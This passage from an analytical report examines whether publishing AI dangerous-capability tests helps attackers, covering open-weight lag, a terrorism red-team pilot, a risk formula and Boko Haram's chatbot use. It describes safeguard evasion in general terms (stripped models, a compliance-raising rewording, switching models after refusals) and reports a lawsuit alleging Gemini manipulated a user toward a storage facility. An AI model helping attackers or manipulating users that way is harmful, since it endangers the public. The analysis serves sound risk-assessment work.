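Amodei was also talking about a competitor, and in the same interview he argued for stricter controls on chip sales to China. ChinaTalk's *China on Dario, DeepSeeking Truth, Ali + DeepSeek* collected reactions from Chinese commentators, one of whom agreed that AI safety matters but warned against using it as a shield for "technological hegemony". The suspicion is reasonable, but CAISI's later tests supported the substance of Amodei's complaint.

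In September 2026 Anthropic did publish results about a rival. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), writing for the company, reported how well an open-weight model from a Chinese developer could build cyberattacks and how often simple techniques got past its safeguards, and contrasted it with Claude. This gave readers much more to check than Amodei's remark had. But the post also put in one place the qualities an attacker would look for, since it described a model that was capable, poorly guarded and downloadable. CAISI had published its own assessment of the same model 12 days earlier, so Anthropic was adding to an existing warning.

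### How far behind the open-weight models are

Another kind of publication estimates how long open-weight models take to catch up to closed ones. AISI found that the leading open-weight models it tested in mid-2026 were about as good at hacking as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. It had measured a gap of six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. Epoch AI estimated a general lag of about three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026. It later estimated a lag of six to seven months for hacking alone (Lee and Barry, 2026, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). The groups used different tests, so these figures don't show whether the gap is growing or shrinking.

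Such estimates make an announcement about a closed model more informative. Steven Adler, who used to lead dangerous-capability testing at OpenAI, made this argument in *Are We Ready for a 'DeepSeek for Bioweapons'?* (Adler, 2025), after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. He treated the launch of a powerful model as a sign that others like it are close behind. Four months after OpenAI previewed o1, DeepSeek roughly matched it with a model that anyone could download. Adler expected the same to happen with the abilities that worried Anthropic, and thought the world wasn't ready.

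On this view, a threshold announcement can matter to an attacker even if the model has excellent safeguards, because it suggests roughly when a similar model with weaker safeguards will arrive. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026. Adding AISI's lag of four to seven months gives a date between August and November, and Fasano and colleagues wrote in late September that models with similar hacking abilities had arrived. But Lee and Barry estimated that the model they were discussing was still behind Mythos Preview.

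Defenders can do the same calculation, and they probably need it more. AISI describes the lag as time for people with access to the best closed models to prepare by finding and fixing weaknesses. Companies need months to plan and fund that work, while a patient attacker can simply wait for news of a new open-weight model. Estimates of the lag therefore seem safer to publish than most other comparisons. However, AISI measured only hacking and warned against drawing conclusions about other abilities. It also couldn't say whether open-weight models would repeat the unusually large jumps that closed models made in April.

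Developers of open-weight models sometimes announce the release date in advance. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported in August that a Chinese company had published high hacking scores for its new model and would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the safeguards. Selected security partners got early access. The company acknowledged that it could not control how people changed or used the model after the release. Attackers and defenders both learned how well the model had scored and when its weights would be available, and most defenders had two weeks to prepare.

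### The Tech Against Terrorism pilot

Few of these publications are specifically about terrorism. Tech Against Terrorism, a London nonprofit that works to disrupt terrorist activity online, built a test of how models respond to terrorists' requests. It released the pilot results at the United Nations on 1 July 2026 in a press release, *AI TERRORISM BLIND SPOT* (2026). The group tested 27 models, 23 of them open-weight, and graded nearly 2,500 responses. Each request was a single message in English, and the testers didn't try again after a refusal.

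About a third of the responses gave usable help beyond what someone could easily find with a web search. Models fully refused 57% of the time. Another 15% of responses opened with a refusal but then supplied the content, so someone who read only the opening words would have counted them as safe. Tech Against Terrorism therefore insists that the severity of the help matters more than the refusal rate, which should not be treated as a safety rating.

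Two of the open-weight models were versions that other people had stripped of their safety training and posted online. They complied with 89% and 100% of requests. Including them raised the overall figure only slightly. If every model received the same number of requests, the other 25 still gave usable uplift in at least 28% of their responses.

The group calls its results a conservative floor, because a real user can keep asking and the pilot covered only 26 of about 150 kinds of misuse. This is a good argument that models are at least as willing to help as the results suggest. But the pilot graded written answers, and nobody tried to carry out an attack with them, so some help that looked usable to a grader might have failed in practice, as good written plans can in biology.

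Tech Against Terrorism also reported that whether a model was open or closed did not separate the safer models from the less safe ones. This finding rests on only four closed models, so it is weak evidence about closed models in general, but it does show that some open-weight models refuse well as released. The developer's care may matter more than whether the weights are public when someone uses a model as released, but it may count for very little when someone is prepared to alter the model or download a version that another person has altered.

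The group's release names the models that ranked safest and one developer whose models ranked near the bottom. It doesn't identify the two stripped versions, and it gives the overall rates of uplift and refusal for all 27 models together. It also describes a change of wording that made models much more likely to comply, and lists subjects on which they seldom refused. These details may help an attacker more than the names do, because they apply to many models at once. Developers need them to improve their safeguards, but the group could have sent them privately.

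Adam Hadley, the group's executive director, wants specialists to publish such tests so that people can compare models, criticise the methods and credit developers who did the work properly. He complains that public leaderboards update capability scores within hours of a model's release, while developers mostly test safety in private and against their own standards. The group can give credit by naming only the models that did well, and an attacker would learn little from that except which models to avoid. To allow the comparison Hadley wants, it would also have to name the models that did badly.

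### Displacement and flaws that stay

Someone refused by a closed model can use a published comparison to choose another model, which makes displacement easier. How much harm follows depends partly on how capable that second model is.

Axios reported that Hugging Face, which hosts open-weight models, used one to investigate a breach after the safeguards on leading American models stopped them from helping. An attacker who gets the same refusals can also switch to an open-weight model. In GuidePoint Security's *AI export controls fail their first real test*, a consultant said that users of Russian-language forums were discussing how easily people could adapt one open-weight model for hacking within days of its release, but forum talk is weak evidence that attackers used it.

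Safeguards on closed models still help, even though attackers can switch to open ones. An attacker who switches may have to accept a model that is several months behind, and running it privately takes some skill and equipment. Some people will give up at the first refusal. But the safeguards protect less when a good alternative is free, and the narrowing gap in AISI's results suggests that open models were catching up with closed ones at hacking by mid-2026.

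Published flaws also last longer in open-weight models. Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds* covered an investigation that named the chatbots it tested. Meta told CNN that it had taken steps to fix the problem, and Google and OpenAI said they had introduced new models. A new test would be better evidence than the companies' own statements. But a provider can change a closed model for all its users at once, as Anthropic did when it added a filter to Fable 5 in July 2026. An attacker using an old article about a closed model may therefore find that the weakness is gone, while a report of a weakness in an open-weight model stays accurate for as long as someone keeps a copy of the files.

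In computer security, a researcher usually tells the maker about a flaw, waits for a fix and then publishes. This works less well for open models, because no fix can reach every copy after release, so waiting only gives other defenders time to prepare. The best time to find a serious problem is before the developer releases the weights, when it can still delay or cancel the release. The two institutes published their assessment of Kimi K3 four days before the planned release. That was early enough in principle, but it left Moonshot very little time to change anything, and the company published the weights on 27 July.

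The danger from an old open-weight model may fade faster in hacking than in biology. Software companies fix the flaws that the model can exploit, and better models soon make it a poor choice. But a model that can help someone make a known pathogen will remain useful for that, because people's vulnerability to the pathogen can't be patched like a software flaw.

### The case for naming models

The companies' responses to CNN suggest that naming a model puts pressure on its developer. A general finding that "some chatbots" help with violence lets each company assume or publicly claim that the problem lies with the others. A result that names the model is harder to ignore, and other people can repeat the test to see whether the company has fixed the problem.

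This seems less likely to work on developers of open-weight models, who can't fix models they have already released, though criticism might influence the next version. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 seemed to resist hijacking and attempts to talk it out of its refusals better than other Chinese open-weight models. Its developer might have made this improvement in response to criticism of earlier Chinese models or for ordinary commercial reasons.

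Buyers need warnings to name the model for more practical reasons. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) reported in November that American companies already used Chinese open-weight models widely and that much of this use was hard to track. A business can't do much with a warning that an unnamed model has a security problem. It also can't rely on its cloud provider to have checked. According to Microsoft's documentation, quoted in Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, models the company doesn't sell directly "have not been evaluated by Microsoft".

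Most buyers need different information from attackers, though. A bank that adds a model to its customer service wants to know whether outsiders can hijack it and whether the code it writes is secure. It has less use for details of which biology questions the model will answer. CAISI's report on GLM-5.2 includes both kinds of result, but the argument about buyers mainly supports naming models in the security results. For the biology results, testers could brief regulators and hosting companies privately, or publish without naming the models.

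The Just Security article argues that test results should be published with the models' names because governments may need to justify restrictions, and that a ban on Chinese models without published evidence would look arbitrary to businesses and allied governments. Its author, who used to lead AI diplomacy at the State Department, also gives a reason to doubt that private warnings are enough. CAISI tested DeepSeek's R1 within a week of its release in January 2025, but the results stayed inside the government for months while the Commerce Department's leaders failed to reach a decision.

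## How much an announcement adds to the risk: a worked estimate

Publishing test results that name the models creates some risk that attackers will use the results. Nobody has measured that risk, but a simple formula can show what an announcement would have to change, and by how much, before its harm outweighed the benefit of the safeguards that came with it.

### The formula

The expected number of successful attacks is the number of people who want to carry one out, times the share of them who try it with AI, times their average chance of success. To get that average, multiply each model's chance of success by the share of attempts that use it, then add up the results:

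E = N × t × (s₁p₁ + s₂p₂ + …)

Here N is the number of people who intend to attack, and t is the share of them who try with AI. For the first model, s₁ is its share of those attempts and p₁ is the chance that an attempt using it succeeds.

The two accusations against announcements concern different parts of the formula. An announcement that spreads the idea of using AI raises t, while one that helps attackers choose a model shifts the shares towards models with a higher p. Safeguards lower p for the models that have them.

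The chance of success, p, depends on every step from the person's first question to the attack, including whether the model helps, whether its help is correct, and whether the person can get the materials and do the practical work. For biological weapons, the difficulty of the practical work probably keeps p low whichever model someone uses.

### An invented example

All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose 1,000 people want to commit a certain kind of attack and 2% of them, or 20 people, try it with AI. Sixteen use model A, a guarded closed model that gives each of them a 0.1% chance of success. The other four use model B, an open-weight model that gives each of them a 0.4% chance. Each group contributes 0.016 expected successful attacks, for a total of 0.032, or about one successful attack for every 31 populations like this one.

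The developer of model A then adds safeguards that cut its users' chance of success to 0.02%. What happens next depends on how people respond:

| Situation | People who try | Share using B | Expected attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the new safeguards | 20 | 20% | 0.032 |
| Safeguards added silently | 20 | 20% | 0.0192 |
| Safeguards announced, more people try | 30 | 20% | 0.0288 |
| Safeguards announced, more people try and choices shift | 30 | 50% | 0.063 |

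In the third row, the announcement raises attempts from 2% to 3%. With the safeguards and the announcement together, the risk is still 10% lower than at the start, but it is 50% higher than if the developer had said nothing. The 50% figure is the better measure of what the announcement added, though a developer defending its whole policy would naturally quote the 10% reduction.

In the fourth row, the risk is nearly twice what it was at the start and more than three times what it would be with silent safeguards. The extra attempts multiply the risk under silent safeguards by 1.5, and the shift towards B multiplies it by another 2.2. The shift has such a large effect because an attempt with B is now 20 times as likely to succeed as one with A, up from four times before the new safeguards. An announcement that sends people elsewhere therefore matters more when closed models have better safeguards.

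With attempts at 3%, a small shift toward B is enough to cancel the benefit. The risk passes its starting level once B's share exceeds about 23%, only three points above where it began. If attempts had stayed at 2%, B's share could have risen to about 37% before the risk passed that level. If nobody had changed models, attempts could have risen to about 3.3%.

The figure for silent safeguards is probably too optimistic, because someone whom model A refuses may try B without having read any announcement. If refusals alone raised B's share to 35%, the risk would be 0.0306 and the safeguards would have achieved little. The estimated harm from announcing should therefore count only attackers who switch to B because of the announcement.

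The assumed rise in attempts may also be too large. If most people who might try have already heard that AI could help, another announcement might raise attempts only from 2% to 2.2%. With the shares unchanged, the result is 0.0211, still about a third below the starting level. We can't tell from this example which of these cases is closest to the truth, but it suggests that evidence about how attackers choose models is at least as useful as evidence about what gave them the idea.

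### What a danger ranking adds to an ordinary leaderboard

An attacker who never sees a dangerous-capability test can still choose a model from public leaderboards for mathematics, coding and general knowledge. If a danger ranking puts the same model first, it doesn't change that choice. If it puts a different model first, the added risk is the number of people who follow the danger ranking times the improvement in their chance of success. Suppose five of the 30 people in the example switch from a model that gives them a 0.4% chance to one that gives them 0.5%. That adds 0.005 expected successful attacks. For an attacker who considers only open-weight models, the same calculation applies to the top open-weight model on each list.

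How much a danger ranking adds therefore depends on how closely dangerous ability tracks general ability. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) measured this for 26 chat models. It combined 12 ordinary benchmarks into one general capability score, then compared that score with results on a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge. The correlations were 0.875 for biology, 0.811 for chemistry and 0.860 for cybersecurity, where 1 would mean the two rankings had the same order. (The paper prints these figures as negative because it counts hazardous knowledge against a model.) For comparison, it cites a correlation of 0.815 between the mathematics sections of the SAT and ACT, two American college admissions tests.

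This suggests that a 2024 attacker could have learned most of the order from an ordinary leaderboard. But the sample ranged from tiny models to fairly large ones, and almost any test will rank a large model above a tiny one. An attacker cares about the order of the best few models, and a high correlation across the whole list is much less informative about that.

Newer data on ordinary benchmarks show both the general pattern and this problem. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks, and 0.90 between individual benchmarks and its own general index, although for one benchmark the figure was only 0.46. It warned that correlations tend to be higher when a benchmark covers models released many years apart. General leaderboards are also correlated. *Frontier Lag* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.934, across 53 models, between Epoch AI's index and Chatbot Arena,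 where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) found positive correlations between all 28 pairs of eight benchmarks.

None of these newer figures measures dangerous ability directly, and the evidence that does is patchier. *FUSE* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 commercial models and found that hazardous knowledge in chemistry and biology had risen within every model family over 41 months of releases, as one would expect if such knowledge grows with general ability. Hacking ability seems to track general ability less closely, since Epoch AI estimated a longer lag for open-weight models in hacking than in general ability. The estimates date from different months, so the comparison is imprecise, but someone choosing an open-weight model by its general score might slightly overrate its hacking ability.

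Specialised tests can also reveal differences between models that score about the same on older tests. In its review of Mythos Preview, Epoch AI explains that people first compared two leading closed models on hacking benchmarks where both scored close to the maximum, so the models seemed about equal. One group of results also came from an early version of one model. Harder tests later showed a clear difference. Anyone with only the older scores would have missed it, including defenders deciding how urgently to act.

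In biology, the differences between leading models may matter less. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a test of practical laboratory knowledge about dangerous human pathogens. Every model compared beat the human experts, with scores from 48.3% to 61%. If all the leading models can outscore experts on such a test, a beginner's own skill is likely to limit their progress more than whether they use the first- or fourth-ranked model. But these were written questions, and a 13-point difference could still matter on a long project where one wrong answer ruins the work.

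A developer can also reduce a model's dangerous ability separately from its general ability. One method is unlearning, which means altering a trained model to remove particular knowledge. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) describes an unlearning technique that lowered scores on hazardous knowledge while largely preserving general ability, though it cautions that a lower score doesn't prove that the dangerous ability has gone. If only some developers remove hazardous knowledge, a high place on an ordinary leaderboard becomes a poor sign of dangerous ability, and an attacker learns more from a danger ranking than if no developer had done so.

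### Willingness is harder to predict but easier to test

A model's leaderboard position is a much weaker guide to whether it will help an attacker. Ren and colleagues found that models with higher general scores were, if anything, slightly worse at resisting attempts to trick them into harmful answers, with correlations between −0.28 and −0.43. Two later results suggest similarly weak or complicated relationships.

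*PropensityBench* (2025) found a correlation of only about 0.10 between a model's leaderboard score and how often it chose a forbidden, harmful tool under pressure. Experts at the American company Scale AI reviewed the test scenarios. Choosing such a tool is a rough measure of a model's willingness to help an attacker, since nobody in the test asked for help with an attack. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, found that the most capable models often had lower safety scores in biology.

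A model's reputation for caution is also a poor guide to whether it will refuse harmful requests. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) compared how often 21 models refused harmless requests with how often they complied with harmful ones, and found almost no relationship (a correlation of −0.032). A model that often refuses harmless requests may therefore still help an attacker.

Tables of refusal rates therefore contain information that leaderboards lack. In *BioTIER*, Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026) put 398 risky biology questions to 52 models, whose refusal rates ranged from 5.6% to 96.4%. They warn of "model shopping", in which a person takes a question to whichever capable model will answer it, and point out that this takes no technical expertise beyond knowing which models exist.

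That last point also limits what the table adds, because an attacker can find a model that will answer by trying a few. The most permissive model in the study answered 95% of the questions, and using six models raised this only to 97.5%. Trying a model also shows its current behaviour, while a published table can go out of date quickly. When Marshall and colleagues retested four closed models within weeks, the refusal rates of three had moved by 12 to 28 percentage points, in both directions.

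But Marshall and colleagues checked only whether a response contained the substance of what the question asked for, not whether it was accurate or complete. A permissive model can have a very low p if its advice is wrong. The hard part of choosing a model is finding one that both answers and is accurate, so a publication that reports both qualities together would help an attacker more than a refusal table alone.

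Jin and colleagues want that kind of publication for regulators, who now have to piece together separate tests of knowledge, refusals and harmful answers that use different models and scales. In their results, models with similar knowledge differed markedly in how well they resisted repeated pressure. The scattered evidence is an obstacle for attackers too.

### Which attackers gain

The formula treats everyone who tries as equally able, but an announcement will help some people far more than others. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, offer a way to work out who would benefit most. They wrote after OpenAI delayed releasing its GPT-2 language model for fear that people would use it to mass-produce fake text, and they asked when publishing AI research helps attackers more than defenders.

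According to Shevlane and Dafoe, how much a publication helps attackers depends on whether they would have got the knowledge anyway, by discovering it or hearing it from other attackers, and on whether they can understand the publication and have the resources to act on it. The attackers who gain most are in what Shevlane and Dafoe call a "Goldilocks zone", capable enough to use the knowledge but not to find it alone.

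The ranking is most useful to people with moderate skill and resources, such as a small group that has a programmer who can run a downloaded model but no expert to judge the model's advice on biology. A state hacking unit gains little from the ranking because it can run its own tests on any model it can get. Someone who has never heard of open-weight models and wouldn't read a technical report also gains little.

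The zone changes with what someone publishes. Shevlane and Dafoe give the example of ready-made code for exploiting a software flaw, which people with very little expertise can use. A headline that AI can help with an attack is also easy to understand, so it reaches people who would get nothing from a table of scores, but it doesn't give them the skill to carry out the attack.

In the invented example, the ten extra people whom the announcement prompts to try may be less capable than the 20 who thought of it themselves. If their chance of success is a tenth of the others', the risk rises from 0.0192 to about 0.0202, rather than to 0.0288. But Zawahiri was a senior figure with an organisation behind him, so it would be unwise to rely on the extra people being less capable.

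People who switch models after studying the rankings may be more capable than average, because reading test results and running an open-weight model both take some skill. Three people with a 2% chance each add as much risk as 15 with a 0.4% chance. A few careful readers could therefore add more risk than many people who saw the headline, and an average can hide this difference.

Shevlane and Dafoe also reject the common excuse that someone else will soon publish the same thing. They think researchers should ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. One more threshold announcement may add almost nothing to t, but a policy under which every developer makes them has a larger effect, so the formula's result depends on which of the two effects is used.

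### What the formula leaves out

The values of p are mostly guesses, and test scores are a poor proxy for p. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cautions that performance in controlled settings gives only limited insight into real attacks. For example, success at finding flaws in source code doesn't reliably carry over to systems whose code the attacker can't see. A model that scores twice as high as another may not double an attacker's chance of success.

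The formula also counts all attacks equally, regardless of how many people each would kill. To estimate the net harm, we would have to subtract the damage the attacker would probably have done without AI.

Deterrence could make an announcement safer than silence. Suppose the developer of model A announces that it monitors conversations, and five of the 16 people using A give up. The risk falls only from 0.0192 to 0.0182, because the safeguards had already made those five unlikely to succeed. If the same five people move to B instead, the risk rises to 0.0382. On these numbers, 19 people would have to give up to offset each one who switches. That ratio assumes that people who switch can use B as well as its existing users can, but someone who had relied on an ordinary app may not be able to.

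The estimate's largest omission is probably the benefit to defenders. A warning that leads DNA suppliers to check their orders, or companies to fix their software, lowers attackers' chance of success with every model, including B. In the example, better defences would have to cut that chance by a third to cancel the effect of the extra attempts. If attackers' choice of model had also shifted to 50/50, the cut would have to be about a half to return the risk to its starting level, and about 70% to match silent safeguards.

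Shevlane and Dafoe's framework suggests where cuts of this size are plausible. A warning helps most when defenders didn't already know about the problem and an effective remedy exists that people can easily adopt. Software problems often meet these conditions, biological ones less often. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will reduce security in a significant share of cases, more often than publishing software flaws does. But their conclusion is about research that could itself help people misuse AI, and a test result that contains no method should usually help an attacker less.

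There is some evidence that announcing a hacking capability can help defenders a lot. For the same review, Epoch AI counted the serious software flaws that 21 notable organisations recorded. The number was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April 2026, when Anthropic announced the model, and 262% above it in May. Finding a flaw is only the first step towards fixing it, and the announcement wasn't the only cause of the rise, since Anthropic's restricted release also came with up to $100 million in usage credits. Epoch AI thinks the extra spending may explain much of the rise, because earlier models were already good at finding flaws. Even so, the money and attention came with a public claim that the danger had grown, and an estimate that counts only attackers leaves out the help they gave defenders.

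## How violent groups and criminals learn about AI and choose models

The clearest evidence that warnings spread the idea of using AI would be an attacker citing one, as Zawahiri did with earlier warnings about biological weapons. A jump in violent people's interest in AI soon after an announcement would also be evidence, if it were larger than the general growth in chatbot use. The clearest evidence that warnings influence the choice of model would be someone quoting a test result, or users moving to a model soon after testers described it as unusually capable or compliant.

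Evidence this good is rare. Researchers and companies more often report which tools people used, and perhaps a reason, so we have to ask whether habit, price or easy access would explain the choice just as well.

### Boko Haram's training sessions

The most detailed evidence comes from north-east Nigeria. In July 2026 Antonia Juelich, a researcher at Cambridge University, published a study of how the jihadist movement Boko Haram uses AI. Juelich held 57 face-to-face interviews with 27 former members from its two rival factions, one of which is aligned with Islamic State. According to ADF Magazine, the interviewees included mid-level commanders and technical specialists who were last involved in 2024.

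They learned about AI from other jihadists. HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks* reports that foreign operatives, some linked to Islamic State, trained selected commanders between 2023 and 2025. About 30 to 50 leaders and fighters attended one session. The trainers supplied laptops, set up accounts, taught people how to question a chatbot and kept helping them afterwards. Chow (2026), in *Boko Haram exploited US and Chinese AI chatbots for attacks*, describes a former commander who first saw OpenAI's logo at one of these sessions, in 2023 or 2024.

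Both factions set up dedicated AI units, which ASIS International's *Terrorist Groups Use AI as a Battle Consultant* puts at between five and 20 people. Ordinary fighters generally couldn't use the tools, so they passed questions up to the unit or a commander, who asked a chatbot and sent the answer back down. In a group organised like this, a warning can have a large effect even if it reaches few people. If it persuaded one Islamic State trainer that AI was worth teaching, hundreds of fighters could come to rely on AI without having seen the warning. Juelich thinks similar training has probably reached other Islamic State affiliates.

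The units mostly asked about ordinary military problems, such as how to identify captured equipment, repair weapons or plan an attack. They also asked for help with explosives, and sometimes got it. One faction wanted to cross the trenches around army bases. "We saw in a movie how motorcycles can jump over bridges," a former member told Juelich, according to eNCA's *From bombmaking to motorcycle tweaks*, and the group used AI to learn how to do the same. The Decoder's *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning* reports that 18 fighters died in training and eight made the jump. The former member could say that the idea came from a film, so interviews can sometimes reveal where a group got an idea.

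Some interviewees said the group had considered mass-casualty weapons. Neither faction has acquired chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, and Juelich describes the group's use of AI as conventional.

### How the units chose a chatbot

The former members named six mainstream products: ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek. The AI units kept accounts and paid subscriptions on several platforms, with help from Islamic State contacts outside Nigeria. When one model refused a request, they could try another. One commander described the restrictions as manageable.

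The units seem to have treated the chatbots as largely interchangeable, and neither HSToday nor ASIS International mentions any interviewee who had consulted a published test. They could easily find out which chatbot would answer, so a table of refusal rates would have helped them very little. Finding out whether an answer was correct could get people killed, as the motorcycle training did, but published tests of biology or hacking would not have helped them judge answers about motorcycles.

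Juelich did not measure how much AI improved the group's abilities and does not claim that it enabled attacks that would otherwise have been impossible. Ingram, in *The Handler Was the App*, points out that the study consists of testimony, with no chat logs or forensic evidence. Former members may exaggerate, several of them may be describing the same sessions, and those who left may differ from those who stayed. But Juelich had worked on Boko Haram for almost a decade, and told France 24 in *How jihadist groups like Boko Haram use AI for acts of terror* that getting people to talk still took a lot of trust-building. Detailed accounts from 27 insiders are much better evidence than researchers had before.

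### Training before the threshold announcements

Press accounts give different dates for the interviews. The Washington Examiner's *How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence* (2026) dates them to 2025 and 2026, while Small Wars Journal's *Is AI Moving From Propaganda to Operations in Terrorist Organizations?* (2026) dates them to 2023 and 2024, with some in 2025. The earlier dates are probably those of the AI use the interviewees described, because eNCA reports that they described use in 2023 and 2024, and that one could speak about 2025.

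The training began around 2023, roughly two years before Anthropic and OpenAI made their first threshold announcements in May and July 2025, so those announcements can't have given the trainers the idea. The looser warnings of 2023 are harder to rule out, because some of the first sessions may have taken place after Amodei testified to Congress that July and Harris spoke in November.

But ChatGPT was already famous by then. Fortune (2025) reported that militant groups began using AI as soon as programs like ChatGPT became widely accessible, as we would expect if they had simply noticed a popular new product. Someone inspired by Amodei's testimony would probably have asked about biology, the subject of the early warnings, but the trainers taught commanders to use chatbots for bombs, tactics and everyday problems.

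Juelich interviewed the people who received the training. They could say that foreign trainers introduced them to AI, but probably not how the trainers had become interested in it. The trainers may have read a warning, or they may have been using ChatGPT for months to write propaganda.

The study also provides little evidence about the effect of the 2025 announcements, because most of the interviewees had left Boko Haram before anyone made them. The group's remaining AI units may since have read that newer models could help with biological weapons, but interviewees' memories of 2024 would not show whether this affected the units' plans.

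### Advice in extremist channels

Before Juelich's study, researchers mostly had to rely on what extremists posted online, which gave a misleading picture of Boko Haram. A June 2025 article from the Global Network on Extremism and Technology (GNET, 2025) described terrorist groups in Africa as using AI with "little sophistication", and mentioned video editing by Boko Haram's Islamic State faction. According to the former members, foreign operatives had by then been training the faction's commanders for up to two years.

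Online advice is more useful as evidence of how supporters choose tools, because the people giving it have to offer reasons. The most common reason is privacy. In July, GNET (2025) described a guide to AI tools that an unofficial pro-Islamic State media outlet had shared in April 2025. The guide paid particular attention to security and privacy. Alice, which sells AI security services, found the same outlet promoting privacy-first tools and endorsing a specific product between April and September 2025.

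Islamic State's Afghan branch ranked mainstream AI models in its English-language magazine, according to Newser's *ISIS Offshoot Wants Members to 'Responsibly' Tap Into AI* (2026), which summarises reporting by Politico. The branch sent readers to privacy-focused tools for "sensitive queries" and criticised systems that it believed had links to the Israeli military. A supporter following this advice would care who could read the conversation and who had built the model, and might accept a weaker model to avoid being watched.

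This suggests that a developer's description of its monitoring may influence supporters more than anything else it publishes. Those who might have given up on AI for fear of being watched can follow the magazine's advice and switch tools instead.

Price also affects which model extremists choose. DW's *Could AI help al-Qaeda and other groups plan terror attacks?* (2026) reports that Yuri Neves and Emily Klein of Moonshot, an organisation that counters online threats (not the Chinese developer Moonshot AI), found Telegram channels devoted to AI where extremists shared prompts and split the cost of ChatGPT subscriptions. They probably chose ChatGPT, the best-known chatbot, because they knew it and could pay less by sharing.

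A 117-page study by the Middle East Media Research Institute found supporters of Islamic State and al-Qaeda following the development of AI and discussing how they might use it. United with Israel, a pro-Israel website, quotes a retired US general's comments on the study. Some of these supporters have probably seen the companies' warnings. It would be useful to know whether discussion of biological weapons on channels used by these supporters rose after May 2025, and whether it rose faster than discussion of AI in general.

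### Counting attacks

Public cases involving AI are increasing. By July 2026, Ingram reports, Tech Against Terrorism, the group behind the pilot that tested 27 models, had recorded more than 30 public cases in which AI gave operational help with terrorism or mass violence. The cases involved at least 11 tools and were linked to more than 70 deaths. A link doesn't mean that the attack would have failed without AI.

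Researchers at the publication Militant Wire found a notable rise in plots using AI during 2025, with cases in the United States, Canada, Israel, Finland, France and Austria. The first threshold announcements came the same year, but the number of known cases would have risen without them, because millions more people were using chatbots by then and police had more reason to search suspects' chat histories.

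The kinds of attack also don't match the announcements well. In May 2025 a 16-year-old in Finland wrote a manifesto with ChatGPT's help before stabbing classmates at school. Warnings about viruses are unlikely to lead someone to use a chatbot to write a document. If the warnings were drawing many people to AI, we would expect more of the new cases to involve biology, like the ricin plot in India.

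In some cases, the person may not have chosen a model for violence. Ingram describes a Florida man who was using Google's Gemini for shopping lists and travel planning. Two months later, in September 2025, he went armed to a storage facility near Miami airport, and he died by suicide within days. His father's lawsuit alleges that Gemini's messages convinced him it was a conscious being in captivity and directed him there to free it. The allegations are unproven, and Google says the messages repeatedly identified Gemini as an AI and referred him to a crisis line. If the lawsuit is right, the idea came from a chatbot he was already using for everyday tasks.

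### What Anthropic saw

AI companies can see how people use their products, but often not why people chose them. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes cases of misuse that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic picked the most notable and novel cases, so they are not a representative sample, and they leave out everyone who never tried Claude.

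Only one of the cases, an attempt to copy a model's abilities, involved Fable or Mythos, the models whose dangers Anthropic had publicised most. This is only weak evidence that announcements don't draw attackers to the most capable models, because Anthropic limited Mythos to approved organisations, and Fable was available for only about two months of the period, with strong safeguards. Attackers may have wanted these models but been unable to get access or useful answers, or they may have used them without Anthropic noticing.

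A Russian-speaking extortionist who had previously targeted hotel booking and financial technology platforms turned to the AI industry and attacked about 30 companies in roughly four days. The stated goal was access to a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released, and every attempt failed. Of all these cases, this one looks most like someone pursuing an advertised capability, and news of Mythos Preview could explain it. However, Anthropic gives no motive in its account, and a criminal might want any unreleased model because it could sell for a high price or because newer models are usually better.

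Other criminals used stolen API keys, the codes that let a customer's software use a model and bill the customer for it. Their choice of model depended largely on what their victims had paid for. A French-speaking hacktivist ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys. Affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group that steals data and demands payment, switched to a victim's keys when they found some. Stolen keys cost the thief nothing and make the activity look like the owner's.

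Access to AI models is also resold, and buyers can't be sure which model they are getting. One group offered cheap access to Claude, secretly ran its customers' requests through a different model, and stole their login details. An attacker who chose Claude after carefully studying published results could have been using another model without knowing it.

The best evidence of people choosing a model because it refuses less comes from biology. Anthropic found a platform that served dozens of life-science researchers in regions where the company doesn't offer Claude. The platform's developer knew that refusals annoyed customers, so the service sent requests that Claude would refuse to other, more permissive models. This is displacement, though the developer switched models on the customers' behalf. The developer could learn which requests Claude refused from the platform's own traffic, without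 a published table of refusals. Anthropic identified the alternative only as a competitor's model, so its report didn't advertise it.

In another case, a researcher spent weeks using Claude to plan risky experiments on bird flu. Anthropic's filters blocked such work on its stronger models, so the researcher used two of its weakest. The company estimated that these gave only limited help, mostly with data analysis and study design. More permissive models existed elsewhere, but perhaps the researcher didn't know about them, or found them worse or harder to use.

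The people in both cases are working scientists, and Anthropic does not claim they meant harm. A terrorist might be more determined to find a model that answers, or much less able to find one. Anthropic also has an interest in showing that its safeguards push people towards weaker tools and competitors.

Most banned hackers seem to want ordinary programming help. Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026) summarises Anthropic's analysis of 832 accounts it banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. About two-thirds of the accounts were used to build attack tools, which was the most common use. Someone looking for a model to write code can read an ordinary coding leaderboard or ask a programmer.

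### Why most groups prefer simple tools

Many specialists doubt that terrorists will go looking for the most dangerous model. According to analysts and US officials quoted by ASIS International, terrorist organisations usually adopt technology "cautiously, selectively, and pragmatically". A group that already has guns and explosives will want a cheap tool that works, and a familiar chatbot can help it with those weapons.

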